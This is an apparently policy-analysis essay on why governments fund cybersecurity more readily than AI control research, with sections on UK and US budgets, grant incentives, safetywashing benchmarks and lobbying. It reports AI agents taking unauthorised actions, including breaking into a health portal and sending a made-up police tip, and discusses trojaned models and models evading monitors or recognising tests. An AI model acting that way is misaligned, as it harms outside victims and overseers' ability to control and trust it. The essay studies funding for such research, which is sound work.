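In January 2026 the British government announced a £210 million plan to protect public services from hackers (Computer Weekly, *UK government to spend £210m on public sector cyber resilience*, 2026). That is slightly less than AISI's whole planned budget for the four years to March 2030, only part of which goes to control research.

Computer security is easier to fund than work on the control problem because governments already have agencies that buy it, attacks do visible damage and usually have a culprit, officials can count the results, and the national-security argument remains persuasive when governments change. A minister could favor computer security for all these reasons without dismissing the control problem as unimportant.

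### Agencies that already buy security

A minister who wants to spend more on cyber defence can give the money to an office that already has staff, suppliers and government customers. In Britain that is usually the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The January plan added a central Cyber Unit to coordinate departments. There was no such office for work on deceptive AI models until 2023, when the government set up the body that became AISI.

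In the United States, defence and intelligence agencies were funding research on attacks against AI models well before ChatGPT came out. In 2019, DARPA started a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to develop defences against inputs crafted to fool a model, such as a printed patch that stops an image recogniser from noticing an object. Existing defences tended to work against one type of attack. DARPA wanted defences that worked against many, and a theory of why models are so easy to fool. The programme's teams released open-source tools for attacking and testing models, and in 2024 DARPA passed results to the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI.

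IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, started TrojAI the same year. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, usually by tampering with its training data. The model works normally until a trigger appears in its input. For example, it might classify every stop sign correctly except those with a yellow sticky note, which it classifies as speed-limit signs. IARPA paid teams to build detectors that could estimate the probability that a finished model contained a trojan.

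GARD counted as computer security under the adversary test because a person crafts the hostile inputs. TrojAI, like other work on poisoned training data, is harder to classify. Its detectors looked for behaviour that stays hidden until the conditions are right, much as a deceptive model's behaviour would. Some teams looked for statistical traces of a trojan in the model's weights, and others searched for small changes to the input that would flip its answers. But a goal that nobody planted could have a more complex trigger than a sticky note.

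So an intelligence agency paid for research close to the control problem because it already had a reason to worry about sabotage. It would have been less likely to pay for work on models that become deceptive without an attacker, because studying how machine learning goes wrong is outside its job of catching spies and saboteurs.

Britain is a partial exception because it has a government body, AISI, whose work includes control research. When the Treasury had money for AI risks in October 2026, it could add to AISI's budget as easily as to the NCSC's. The American centre, CAISSI, has a similar role but is too small to spend much on outside research.

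### Damage that people can see

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre dealt with over 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, more than double the year before, according to the government's *security ministers speech to cyberuk 2026* (2026). Some of these cost the state money or put its money at risk, and after an incident like that a minister does not need to explain why security matters. *Cyber security*, an opinion piece by Miller, who works at a security firm, describes an attack on Jaguar Land Rover that shut the carmaker's factories for more than a month. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to keep the company and its suppliers going.

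Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, show how much visibility matters. The flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. PHP's programmers released a fix on 21 October 2026, and the next day governments and companies around the world took sites offline while they installed it, as The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026) reported. In Britain, 32 government services went down for a time, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*.

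The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026) reports that, according to the PHP Foundation, people had known about the flaws since at least 2024, but every proposed fix had drawbacks and work stalled. The foundation blamed a lack of resources and the way its security team made decisions. OpenAI and the security company Wiz then used AI to help uncover how serious the flaws were.

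For about two years, a critical part of computer security was short of money too. PHP is free, and almost everyone who relies on it can leave the cost of maintaining it to someone else. Security work on attacks and shutdowns attracts public money much more reliably than maintenance that nobody notices. Control research into how models come to deceive has the same disadvantage as maintenance.

Visible damage seems to matter more than an identified culprit, as long as people can assume there is one. On 27 November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions announced disruption to some of its online services, and later confirmed that a cyberattack had caused it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the government had not named an attacker when Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs on 30 November that he had ordered an urgent investigation. He had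 also asked for a rapid assessment of cyber defences across government.

Failures of control are also becoming visible. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, says that between July and October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised actions in training or tests. About half affected someone outside the company. One agent got into an Australian government health portal. The executive has a commercial interest in the subject, but the AI companies themselves disclosed these cases.

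AI incidents can take a long time to come to light, though. According to the same article, one of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody noticed for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach in the country 84 days after it happened. When a cyberattack stops customers from ordering groceries, the retailer finds out the same morning. It is also easier for a minister to condemn a foreign state or a criminal gang than a company whose investment the government wants.

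### Results that officials can count

Security programmes produce numbers that officials can put in a press release. When the British government promised better defences against AI threats on 12 October 2026, it could point to two pilot schemes that had used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its systems. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) calls them "potential" vulnerabilities, so the total may include some that no attacker could have used.

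DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025, offered $29.5 million in prizes for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The competition used AI to protect ordinary software. For the final, the organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost per task was about $152. The three winning teams shared $8.5 million, nearly as much as the American centre's annual budget.

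The organisers could calculate a success rate because they had planted the flaws and knew the right answers. TrojAI used the same trick. NIST, which ran the tests, gave each team's detector a set of models, some clean and some with trojans, and scored it by its average error:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

where N is the number of models, p the probability of a trojan that the detector gives for a model, and y is 1 if the model has a trojan and 0 if it does not. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. One that gives 90% to a model with a trojan scores 0.11 on that model, but 2.30 if the model turns out to be clean. A lower score is better, so the formula heavily punishes confident mistakes. A programme manager can compare two teams at a glance and show superiors that the detectors are improving.

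Control researchers can also count results, such as how often a monitor catches a stand-in saboteur. But a stand-in is not a real saboteur, whereas an attacker could exploit a flaw planted in a program like any other flaw. Alignment research has no obvious number to report, because success would mean that a system does not try to do harm, even in situations nobody has tested.

Counts can mislead in security as well. A thousand small repairs look better than two, even if the two are in software as widely used as PHP. The Straits Times reported that the number of software flaws found worldwide was on course in 2026 to roughly double the previous year's record. That could mean that software is getting worse, that AI is making flaws easier to find, or both. But officials who have to justify next year's budget will probably prefer an imperfect number to none.

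### An argument that outlasts governments

Almost every government accepts a duty to protect its country. In its June 2025 spending review, the UK government called keeping the country safe its "first duty" and raised the intelligence agencies' budget by £600 million in real terms. John Healey, chancellor under a new prime minister, used the same phrase for national security in his first Budget 16 months later (Professional Security, 2026).

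The two AI institutes are a test of whether the security argument protects a research body. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office.

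The institute's remit therefore no longer covered bias, but it still included the control problem. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and five months later it launched the Alignment Project. Researchers who study unfair loan decisions had reason to object to the new name, while those who study misaligned models lost little, at least at first. The change does not count as funding drift because the government announced it.

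The new name also cannot explain why the institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024, because it was still called the Safety Institute then. The Conservatives had backed it in March 2024 in the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*, and Labour kept it under its old name for seven months. The word "security" may help more at the next change of government.

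The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute, whose first director left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Commerce Department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

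The centre still exists, which was not certain given its close association with the previous president, but it has not prospered. ABC News reports that in April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a director and fired him within days, and that his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent body, has been running both. In August, members of Congress began to ask why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. The centre can receive at most $10 million a year, the same amount Congress allowed the Safety Institute in 2024.

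Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The focus on security seems to have helped the centre stay open, but not to have increased its funding.

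The defence programmes fared better. GARD and TrojAI began in Trump's first term and continued under Joe Biden, while the AI Cyber Challenge began under Biden and finished under Trump. None had to change its name. This is only modest evidence, because signed contracts often survive an election. But survival was not automatic, since in April 2025 NSF cancelled many university grants on diversity and misinformation, which the new administration opposed.

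### The British Budget of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury announced four sums totalling £415 million under the heading of AI security.

| Item | £ million | Share | What it pays for | Control research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | 40% | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats (£100m); disease surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65m) | No |
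| AISI | 120 | 29% | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards | An unknown part |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | 17% | AI tools that find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy | No, though repairs would also hinder a rogue agent |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | 14% | AI agents that improve the country's cyber defences, including £25m for British companies and innovators | Not as its main purpose |
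| **Total** | **415** | **100%** | | |

Only the AISI money is mainly for studying whether AI systems are dangerous. The other £295 million, or 71%, pays largely for using AI against threats such as disease and hacking. That may be money well spent, but a reader who sees "£415 million for AI security" could easily think all of it goes to making AI itself safer.

The vulnerability centre and the Cyber Shield together get £130 million, or 31% of the package, only slightly more than AISI's £120 million. But all of their money is for cyber defence, whereas AISI has to divide its money among many subjects, including cyberattacks.

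The Budget contained more than the Treasury had listed on 24 October. Professional Security reports that it included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit "to investigate and respond to rogue agentic incidents", and £154 million to strengthen cyber defences. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, gives the total for AI security as "£415m+" and does not mention the unit.

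It is unclear how these sums overlap. The £154 million may include the £130 million for the two cyber programmes. Unless the figures cover different years, it cannot also include the £40 million for the new unit, because the three together come to £170 million. If the £40 million is separate, the package grows to £455 million, and AISI and the new unit together receive 35% of it.

Control research gets at most that 35%, and almost certainly well below it. The unit's job is to investigate and respond to incidents, which may involve little research. AISI has not published how it will divide its money. If a fifth went to control research, that would be £24 million, or 6% of the £415 million, while half would be £60 million, or 14%. The Treasury's announcement gives no basis for choosing between these figures.

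Some control research could also get money from outside the package. The Treasury listed £60 million for a scheme that buys research and development from companies, covering both health care and "AI security, assurance and safe adoption". Companies that build monitors for AI agents or software for hospital appointments could presumably both apply.

The Treasury also did not say over how many years AISI would receive its £120 million. If AISI received it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, its planned budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. That would be a large increase for AISI, and a larger one for control research if the existing teams kept their share.

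The Treasury made its announcement two days after the PHP shutdowns. LBC reported that the package came "in the wake of" the disruption, which is true of the timing, but the shutdowns may not have caused the announcement. The NCSC first announced the Cyber Shield in May, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). On 12 October, more than a week before the fix came out, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised stronger cyber defences and preparations for incidents involving autonomous AI.

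The PHP flaws therefore cannot have inspired the Cyber Shield, but they could still have affected the size of the grant or how prominently ministers presented it. They could more plausibly have prompted the vulnerability centre, since its purpose is to find such flaws, but two days is a short time to design and cost a £70 million centre. The Treasury did not mention PHP when it itemised the package. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentioned the shutdowns alongside the incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems, and either could have strengthened the case for spending.

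### Control research under a security label

The same arguments have also brought the control problem into parts of government that might otherwise have ignored it. The clearest case is AISI, which has "security" in its name and ran a large alignment fund. Another is AI Forge, through which DARPA asked for research on AI control, arguing that the military needs systems it can rely on.

Security agencies now advise on the problem as well. In August 2026 the NCSC warned that AI agents can do things that nobody intended or approved. It urged organisations to confine agents in sandboxes, supervise them and keep the ability to shut them down (MLex, *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning*, 2026; Mascellino, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). All of these measures are precautions against harm by the agent itself.

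In mid-October NIST published guidance on AI incidents with two American security agencies, the NSA and CISA. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to TechRadar, its definition of a control incident leaves out actions caused by prompt injection or by a backdoor in the model. The Mitiga executive considers this a blind spot, because the victim of an agent suffers the same damage whoever is to blame. But the exclusion is useful to a funder because, like the adversary test, it separates outside attackers from the system itself. The guidance also shows that NIST was still publishing on the subject, even though CAISSI had stopped releasing its reports on particular systems.

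The British parliament has taken up the problem through a cyber security bill. The House of Lords added a clause that lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Miller writes that many people see the Hugging Face break-in as the reason for the clause. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Burnham used the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions to argue that people must always keep control over AI systems, although the attackers seem to have used AI as an ordinary tool.

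Little of this pays for research, because guidance costs little and the bill is about reporting. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the measures of 12 October contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

The National Agentic Security Unit could still help research by investigating real incidents and collecting records of agents that went wrong without being told to. These records would be better test material than stand-ins, but the government would have to let researchers see them, and a security agency has good reasons to keep them secret.

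## How academic incentives redirect the money

Most academics who could apply for a grant on the control problem already work on something else. For example, a professor may run a laboratory that works on preventing people from fooling image-recognition programs with doctored pictures. If a government agency announces $1 million grants for research on safe AI, she can describe her present work using the announcement's wording or move part of the laboratory to a new problem, such as models that hide their abilities from testers.

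### Relabel or switch

An economist would compare her options by their expected payoff:

expected payoff = p × G − C

where p is the chance of winning, G the size of the grant, and C the cost of changing her research in order to apply. Relabelling costs almost nothing. Suppose switching costs $150,000, mostly in months of reading, trial experiments and papers that her students don't write in the meantime, and that she has to bear this cost before she applies. The table compares a broad call with one that requires every project to treat the AI system itself as the adversary. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

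| Call | Option | Chance of winning | Chance × grant | Cost of switching | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Relabel | 20% | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Broad | Switch | 20% | $200,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Narrow | Relabel | 3% | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Narrow | Switch | 25% | $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |

Switching pays better only if

(p_switch − p_relabel) × G > C

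With these numbers, it has to raise her chance of winning by more than 15 percentage points, which the narrow call does. The broad call gives reviewers no reason to prefer the new problem, and a bigger grant would not help. Tripling the grant to $3 million would raise both payoffs under the broad call by $400,000, so relabelling would still be $150,000 ahead.

A larger grant does help once the call is narrow. If switching cost her $250,000, it would be worth nothing to her with a $1 million grant, and she would do better to relabel her old work and submit that. Doubling the grant to $2 million would make switching worth $250,000 and relabelling worth $60,000.

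A narrow funding call also needs reviewers who can recognise old work under a new description. If they let through enough of it to raise her chance from 3% to 12%, relabelling is worth $120,000, which is again more than switching is worth.

The formula counts only research money. A professor who is worried or curious about AI may switch fields even at a loss, and switching may also lead to later grants. The formula fits what happened in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which issued a broad call but mostly funded people who already worked on robots, vehicles and other machines, though the programme's strict conditions could also explain that.

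### What it takes to change a scientist's direction

The best evidence on how much money it takes to get scientists to switch topics comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also issues calls for proposals on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children, with roughly $2 million to $3 million set aside for each. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how willing scientists are to change direction for money. He compared the wording of each call with that of scientists' earlier papers, then looked at who applied.

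Scientists mostly applied when a funding call matched their existing work. The amount of money available also mattered, but much less. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times as large an effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30%, much more than any common type of NIH grant pays. As an example of such a modest change, ACSH, a US science advocacy group, describes a researcher who moves from a vaccine for one virus to a vaccine for another, using the same laboratory animal and approach. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a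 "qualitatively small" change at an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding. Myers inferred these sums from scientists' decisions about whether to enter a competition, so they depend on his model of how scientists judge their chances.

He also checked whether winners did what the call asked for. Some equally good proposals had different chances of success because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets, so he could separate the grant's effect from the applicant's talent. Winners published 16% to 24% more than losers, according to ACSH's account of the draft, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, as many researchers returned to their earlier interests.

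Comparing the words in a team's papers would show a change of direction even if the team had only relabelled its existing work with the call's vocabulary. The true change may therefore have been smaller than the measured one.

The $4 million figure probably doesn't carry over to AI. A machine-learning group can start work on a new question within weeks, using the same computers and much of the same code, without breeding new animals or buying new instruments. But Myers attributes the high cost partly to how specialised modern scientists are, and specialists in robot safety or network attacks also took years to train. Both the Alignment Project and AI Forge offered much smaller grants, which will probably attract people whose work is already close to the topic. Very few academics specialise in control research, so many of the nearest candidates will come from robustness, security and the safety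 of machines.

Targeted calls may still be worth the extra cost, because Myers found that they attracted more productive scientists. In 2019, he could not find a grant whose sole purpose was to let a laboratory change its subject. Funders expect papers from the first year, when researchers new to a problem have the least to publish.

### How scientists adapt

For *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, whose shrinking budgets had left them more dependent on outside grants. The physicists had developed strategies for choosing funders and fitting their research to what the funders wanted. These strategies differed between the two countries and between top scientists and the rest, and they affected the content of the research, including how innovative it was.

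Laudel thought the findings would apply to other expensive fields that had moved from regular university budgets to outside grants. Experiments on large AI models fit that description. A theorist who studies how rewards shape an agent's goals needs much less money and can more easily ignore a call for proposals that doesn't suit her.

*Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023), a later review of such studies, separated strategies for obtaining money from changes to the content of research. Relabelling is a way to obtain money without changing the content. Applicants can create a problem for funders by combining the two, for instance by adding one new experiment on a deceptive model to four years of familiar work.

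Other studies also find that researchers adapt to funders' priorities, though to varying degrees. Serrano Velarde (2018), in *The Way We Ask for Money*, cites evidence that researchers who compete for grants tend to fit their agendas to funding programmes and avoid risky projects. The biomedical scientists interviewed for *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* felt considerable pressure to adapt their choice of problem, but the effect varied widely among them. Grimpe, in *Extramural research grants*, found that scientists specialise in certain kinds of grant. A security laboratory that has learned to win defence contracts will therefore have an advantage when a defence agency announces money for AI control.

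Nanotechnology, the study of matter at scales of a few billionths of a metre, is the usual example of a label that researchers applied to work they were already doing. The United States announced its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, but chemists had worked with particles that small for decades. A laboratory that made catalysts could truthfully call itself a nanotechnology laboratory without buying new instruments. Measuring the initiative's success by counting papers with "nano" in the title would have included this existing line of chemistry along with anything new. Counting papers that mention "alignment" likewise mixes relabelled work with new work.

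### Reviewers and unfamiliar ideas

The professor's chance of winning depends on who reads her proposal. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied this with an experiment in a real competition at a US medical school. The school asked for research ideas on diseases of the hormone system and received 150 proposals. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists from inside and outside the field as reviewers and randomly assigned each one 15 proposals. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's names, and the reviewers worked alone. They produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10.

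Highly novel proposals scored poorly. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of possible pairs of its official subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Their main estimate implies that scores dropped by about 2.7 points from the least novel proposal to the most novel. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty, while a little novelty raised scores.

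This result is weaker than it looks because the study could assign reviewers at random but not novelty. It controlled for the applicants' publication records and for features of the applications such as length and references, but it couldn't rule out that very novel ideas really are worse on average.

The finding about expertise is firmer. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, contrary to the common suspicion that they go easy on their own field. The difference between the closest and most distant proposals was about one point. Experts apparently see more of what could go wrong. If the school had used only the closest experts' scores, the average proposal would have moved about 32 places in a ranking of 150.

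Ordinary grant panels may behave differently. Boudreau and colleagues contrast their result with Li's study of NIH committees, in which proposals that cited a committee member's work were more likely to win funding. Those committees knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals, so friendship or a shared school of thought could more easily influence their decisions.

Panels on control research may need outsiders because the field has few senior academics. The experiment suggests that reviewers from computer security or robotics might mark a control proposal generously because they can't see its flaws. But they would also fail to see that a familiar defence against doctored pictures, presented as a defence against deceptive models, wouldn't stop one. Their ignorance therefore helps relabelled work at least as much as genuine control research. If the genuine proposal is also very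 unlike anything published before, reviewers will mark it down for its novelty, while the relabelled one is just novel enough to benefit.

### Publications, jobs and access

Switching fields sets back a young researcher more than it does a professor with a permanent post. A doctoral student has perhaps five years to build a publication record, and in computer science, papers at leading conferences count most for jobs. Computer security has its own leading conferences, but much AI control research appears in reports or on blogs. A student whose best work is on a blog has a harder time with hiring committees, regardless of the work's quality.

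University departments tend to hire by established area and ask senior people in that area for references. A candidate who studies how to break into networks can usually find a department that wants someone in security, but one who studies how to stop a model from deceiving the people overseeing it may have to present herself as a security or machine-learning researcher to be considered, and then write papers that colleagues in that field recognise. A professor who cares about her students' careers therefore has good reason to keep part of her laboratory on familiar problems, even when the grant is for something else.

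Access to models also makes attacks easier to study than hidden goals, so an academic who wants a safe thesis topic may well choose attacks. Anyone with an account can attack a commercial chatbot through its ordinary interface and publish what works. A researcher searching a model for hidden goals usually needs its weights and perhaps its training data, which companies keep secret for their most capable models. Open-weight models are a partial substitute, but reviewers can reasonably question whether results from a small open model would hold for a large closed one.

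Some of these disadvantages have shrunk. The leading machine-learning conferences now accept far more safety papers than they did in 2019, so a student can publish on the subject in places that hiring committees respect. But many of those papers are about outsiders who attack models.

### Benchmarks and safetywashing

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. It gives a student a score to improve before the conference deadline and a reviewer an easy way to judge a project, but the score may not measure safety.

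Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on dozens of language models. They put the models' results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into a matrix B with one row per model and one column per test, and rescaled each column so that every test counted equally. They then found the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, or PC₁. A model's capability score is

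capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

For chat models, this single score captured about 71% of the variation across the tests. The last step was to check whether models with higher capability scores also did better on each safety benchmark. For this they used Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / [m(m² − 1)]

where m is the number of models and dᵢ the difference between a model's rank for capability and its rank for safety. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Anyone who knew which of these models was cleverest could largely predict the safety ranking without running the safety test.

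| What the benchmark should measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising work that people cannot easily check | QuALITY | 89% |
| The same | GPQA | 78% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Alignment with what users prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Resisting requests worded to get past safeguards | Three sets of attacks | −28% to −43% |
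| Avoiding harmful and power-seeking acts in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |

General ability tests correlated with one another at about 68% on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such capability gains as progress on safety, whether on purpose or not.

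Companies already pay to make models more capable, so if a safety score rises whenever a company trains a larger model, a public grant to raise that score buys little that would not have happened anyway. Scores on the benchmarks for alignment and for supervising capable systems, both central to control research, were among those that rose most closely with general ability. Tests of resistance to hostile requests did not have this problem, so a careful academic who wanted to show progress separate from general ability would have found defending against outsiders a convenient subject. But the Sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI results show that control research could also demonstrate such progress. Unlike ETHICS, which tests what a model knows, those benchmarks measure how it tends to behave.

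Ren and colleagues also found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to what a test measures. Vision models are tested for robustness both on ImageNet-A, a collection of naturally confusing photographs, and on pictures altered by a standard method to fool them. Scores on ImageNet-A had a 98% correlation with ordinary accuracy, while scores on the altered pictures had a correlation of −42%. A reviewer who reads only the proposals would have trouble telling which project measures something new.

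A researcher can avoid the problem by comparing safety methods on the same model, so that capability stays fixed. Ren and colleagues accept this but consider it a weak norm, because earlier robustness researchers proposed measures that controlled for general ability and later work drifted away from them. A low correlation with capability also doesn't make a benchmark good. The paper names grant applications as one of three causes of safetywashing, alongside public relations and the habit of counting anything by a famous safety researcher as safety work, but it contains no data on grants, so its claim about them is a reasonable guess.

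The figures are dated, since the models are from 2024 or earlier, but the concern remains. AI companies now commonly report GPQA scores as evidence of scientific ability, which is how the study classified the benchmark. By July 2026, the Singapore Consensus was also warning against safetywashing. Some models now recognise when they are being tested, which has given benchmarks another weakness.

### Drift or recruitment

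A funder may welcome a robotics or security laboratory among the winners. Control research is young and lacks methods that older fields took decades to develop. Security researchers are used to assuming that an attacker knows how the defence works, a sensible way to test a monitor that a clever model may try to evade. Specialists in aircraft and medical devices know how to argue that a system is safe before anyone uses it. A call open only to people with a record in control research would exclude both groups, as well as economists like those in the Alignment Project, and the field would stay small.

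On this view, some apparent drift is recruitment. A newcomer's first project will look much like her old work because that is what she knows how to do, and her next may move further from it. This is a good argument, but funders can't count on that second project, because the winners Myers studied drifted back to their old work when the money ran out.

Relabelling and recruitment can look the same when a grant is awarded, but the later experiments show the difference. Two years into her grant, a professor who used to doctor pictures might be having a language model write hostile inputs to get its own work past a monitor. She would then have changed subject, even if her papers still used the vocabulary of robustness. If she only reports another defence against doctored pictures, she has relabelled her old research.

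A researcher's students are also evidence of whether her laboratory has really moved to a new problem. If it has, it will usually produce a thesis or two on that problem, and some of those students will continue working on it elsewhere. Her work after the grant ends is stronger evidence, because a researcher who was only following the money will describe the same work in the terms of the next call for proposals.

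A funder could test this across a programme by borrowing Myers's comparison. Suppose 20 newcomers win grants and another 20, with equally good proposals, miss out because the budget is too small. If eight of the winners and two of the others are working on the control problem six years later, the grants probably recruited about six people. If eight from each group are, the winners would have moved anyway. The funder would have to release data on rejected proposals, and somebody would have to read the experiments, because a keyword count would include relabelled work.

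The comparison also has to wait until about five years after the grants are made. If AI researchers behave like Myers's medical scientists, a check after three years would count people who are about to leave. NSF made its first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards in 2023, so the comparison would be useful there in about 2028 at the earliest. The Alignment Project announced its grants in February 2026, which moves the date to about 2031.

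## How vested interests shape the choice

Someone has a vested interest in a funding decision if they gain from it whether or not the research helps anyone. A professor who wins a grant on the control problem, for example, benefits even if her research turns out to be useless. Companies, trade associations, charities and learned societies have vested interests too, and unlike most professors, they can try to influence a programme before anyone has written the call for proposals.

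Expertise is different from a vested interest, though the same people often have both. An OpenAI engineer who explains what kind of sandbox might have contained the company's agents in July 2026 is sharing knowledge that a government needs, but OpenAI would also save money if the state paid for the sandbox research. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to people who know the subject, and that in technology these are mostly the dominant companies. A government that excluded everyone with a stake would have hardly any experts to consult.

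Scientists have vested interests too. The Royal Society's *Submission to Autumn 2025 Budget* (2025) argues for investment in research and mentions that science and technology employ just under 3 million people. For the same Budget, techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade association, told the Treasury that the digital economy employs over 2.9 million. The society's fellows know far more about science than the Treasury does, but many of them also run laboratories that depend on public money.

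Showing that a vested interest changed what a government funds requires evidence that the interested party had a stake in the decision, had a way to influence it, and changed where the money went. The stake is usually obvious and the means of influence is often public, but the effect on funding is much harder to show.

The tobacco industry's influence on research funding is unusually well documented. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes a council that tobacco companies set up in the 1950s to pay independent scientists to study tobacco and health. By 1986 it had spent over $130 million, mostly on research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The people in charge, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine is addictive. The companies also worked with politicians to bar one of their critics from federal health funding. Lawsuits later exposed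 the motives behind the council's grants. Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable documents for technology companies, and say they cannot prove that those companies intend to influence academics.

### Why small groups organise better

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few people with much to gain often defeat a public with little to lose. In a simple version of his argument, someone will pay for a campaign alone only if

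Δp × g > c

where Δp is how far the campaign shifts the chance of the decision they want, g is what that decision is worth to them, and c is the cost of the campaign.

Suppose a government is considering spending £100 million on tools that monitor AI agents. Five suppliers would each profit by £4 million, and 30 million taxpayers would each pay about £3.30. A campaign that costs £200,000 and raises the chance of the purchase by 10 percentage points is worth £400,000 to a supplier. An equally effective campaign against the purchase is worth 33p to a taxpayer who opposes it.

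Even a supplier would rather let the other four pay. Olson argued that associations keep their members by offering them something outsiders can't get. techUK, for example, arranged a members-only webinar on the 2025 Budget. It reports having more than 1,100 members, most of them small or medium-sized firms (techUK, 2025).

If control research prevented a disaster, nearly everyone would benefit, but few people would gain enough personally to campaign for it. AI companies would gain enough, because they need models that customers can trust. Olson's theory of collective action therefore predicts that much of the lobbying for control research will come from these companies and will favour the parts they can use. A wealthy philanthropist can also pay for a campaign alone.

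Groups other than AI companies are also organised interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, health care, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose income AI may threaten. The theory predicts which groups will organise, but not which will succeed.

### What companies and trade bodies ask for

After the British Budget of October 2026, techUK pointed out that its submission had asked for more money for AISI and called the result "a welcome win". Its members stand to gain because a respected national institute makes British AI products easier to sell, and some members may sell testing services themselves. The submission is a public document, and any organisation can send one to the Treasury.

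techUK's effect on AISI's funding is doubtful, because the government had its own reasons to give the institute more money. It had already pledged £240 million to AISI in June 2025, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and by October 2026 it was also responding to AI agents that had broken into outside systems. Of techUK's other requests, the government granted more money for buying research from companies but refused tax support for small firms that adopt AI and an investment credit for open-source AI. If techUK's influence had decided the package, the group would probably have won more of the measures that pay its members directly.

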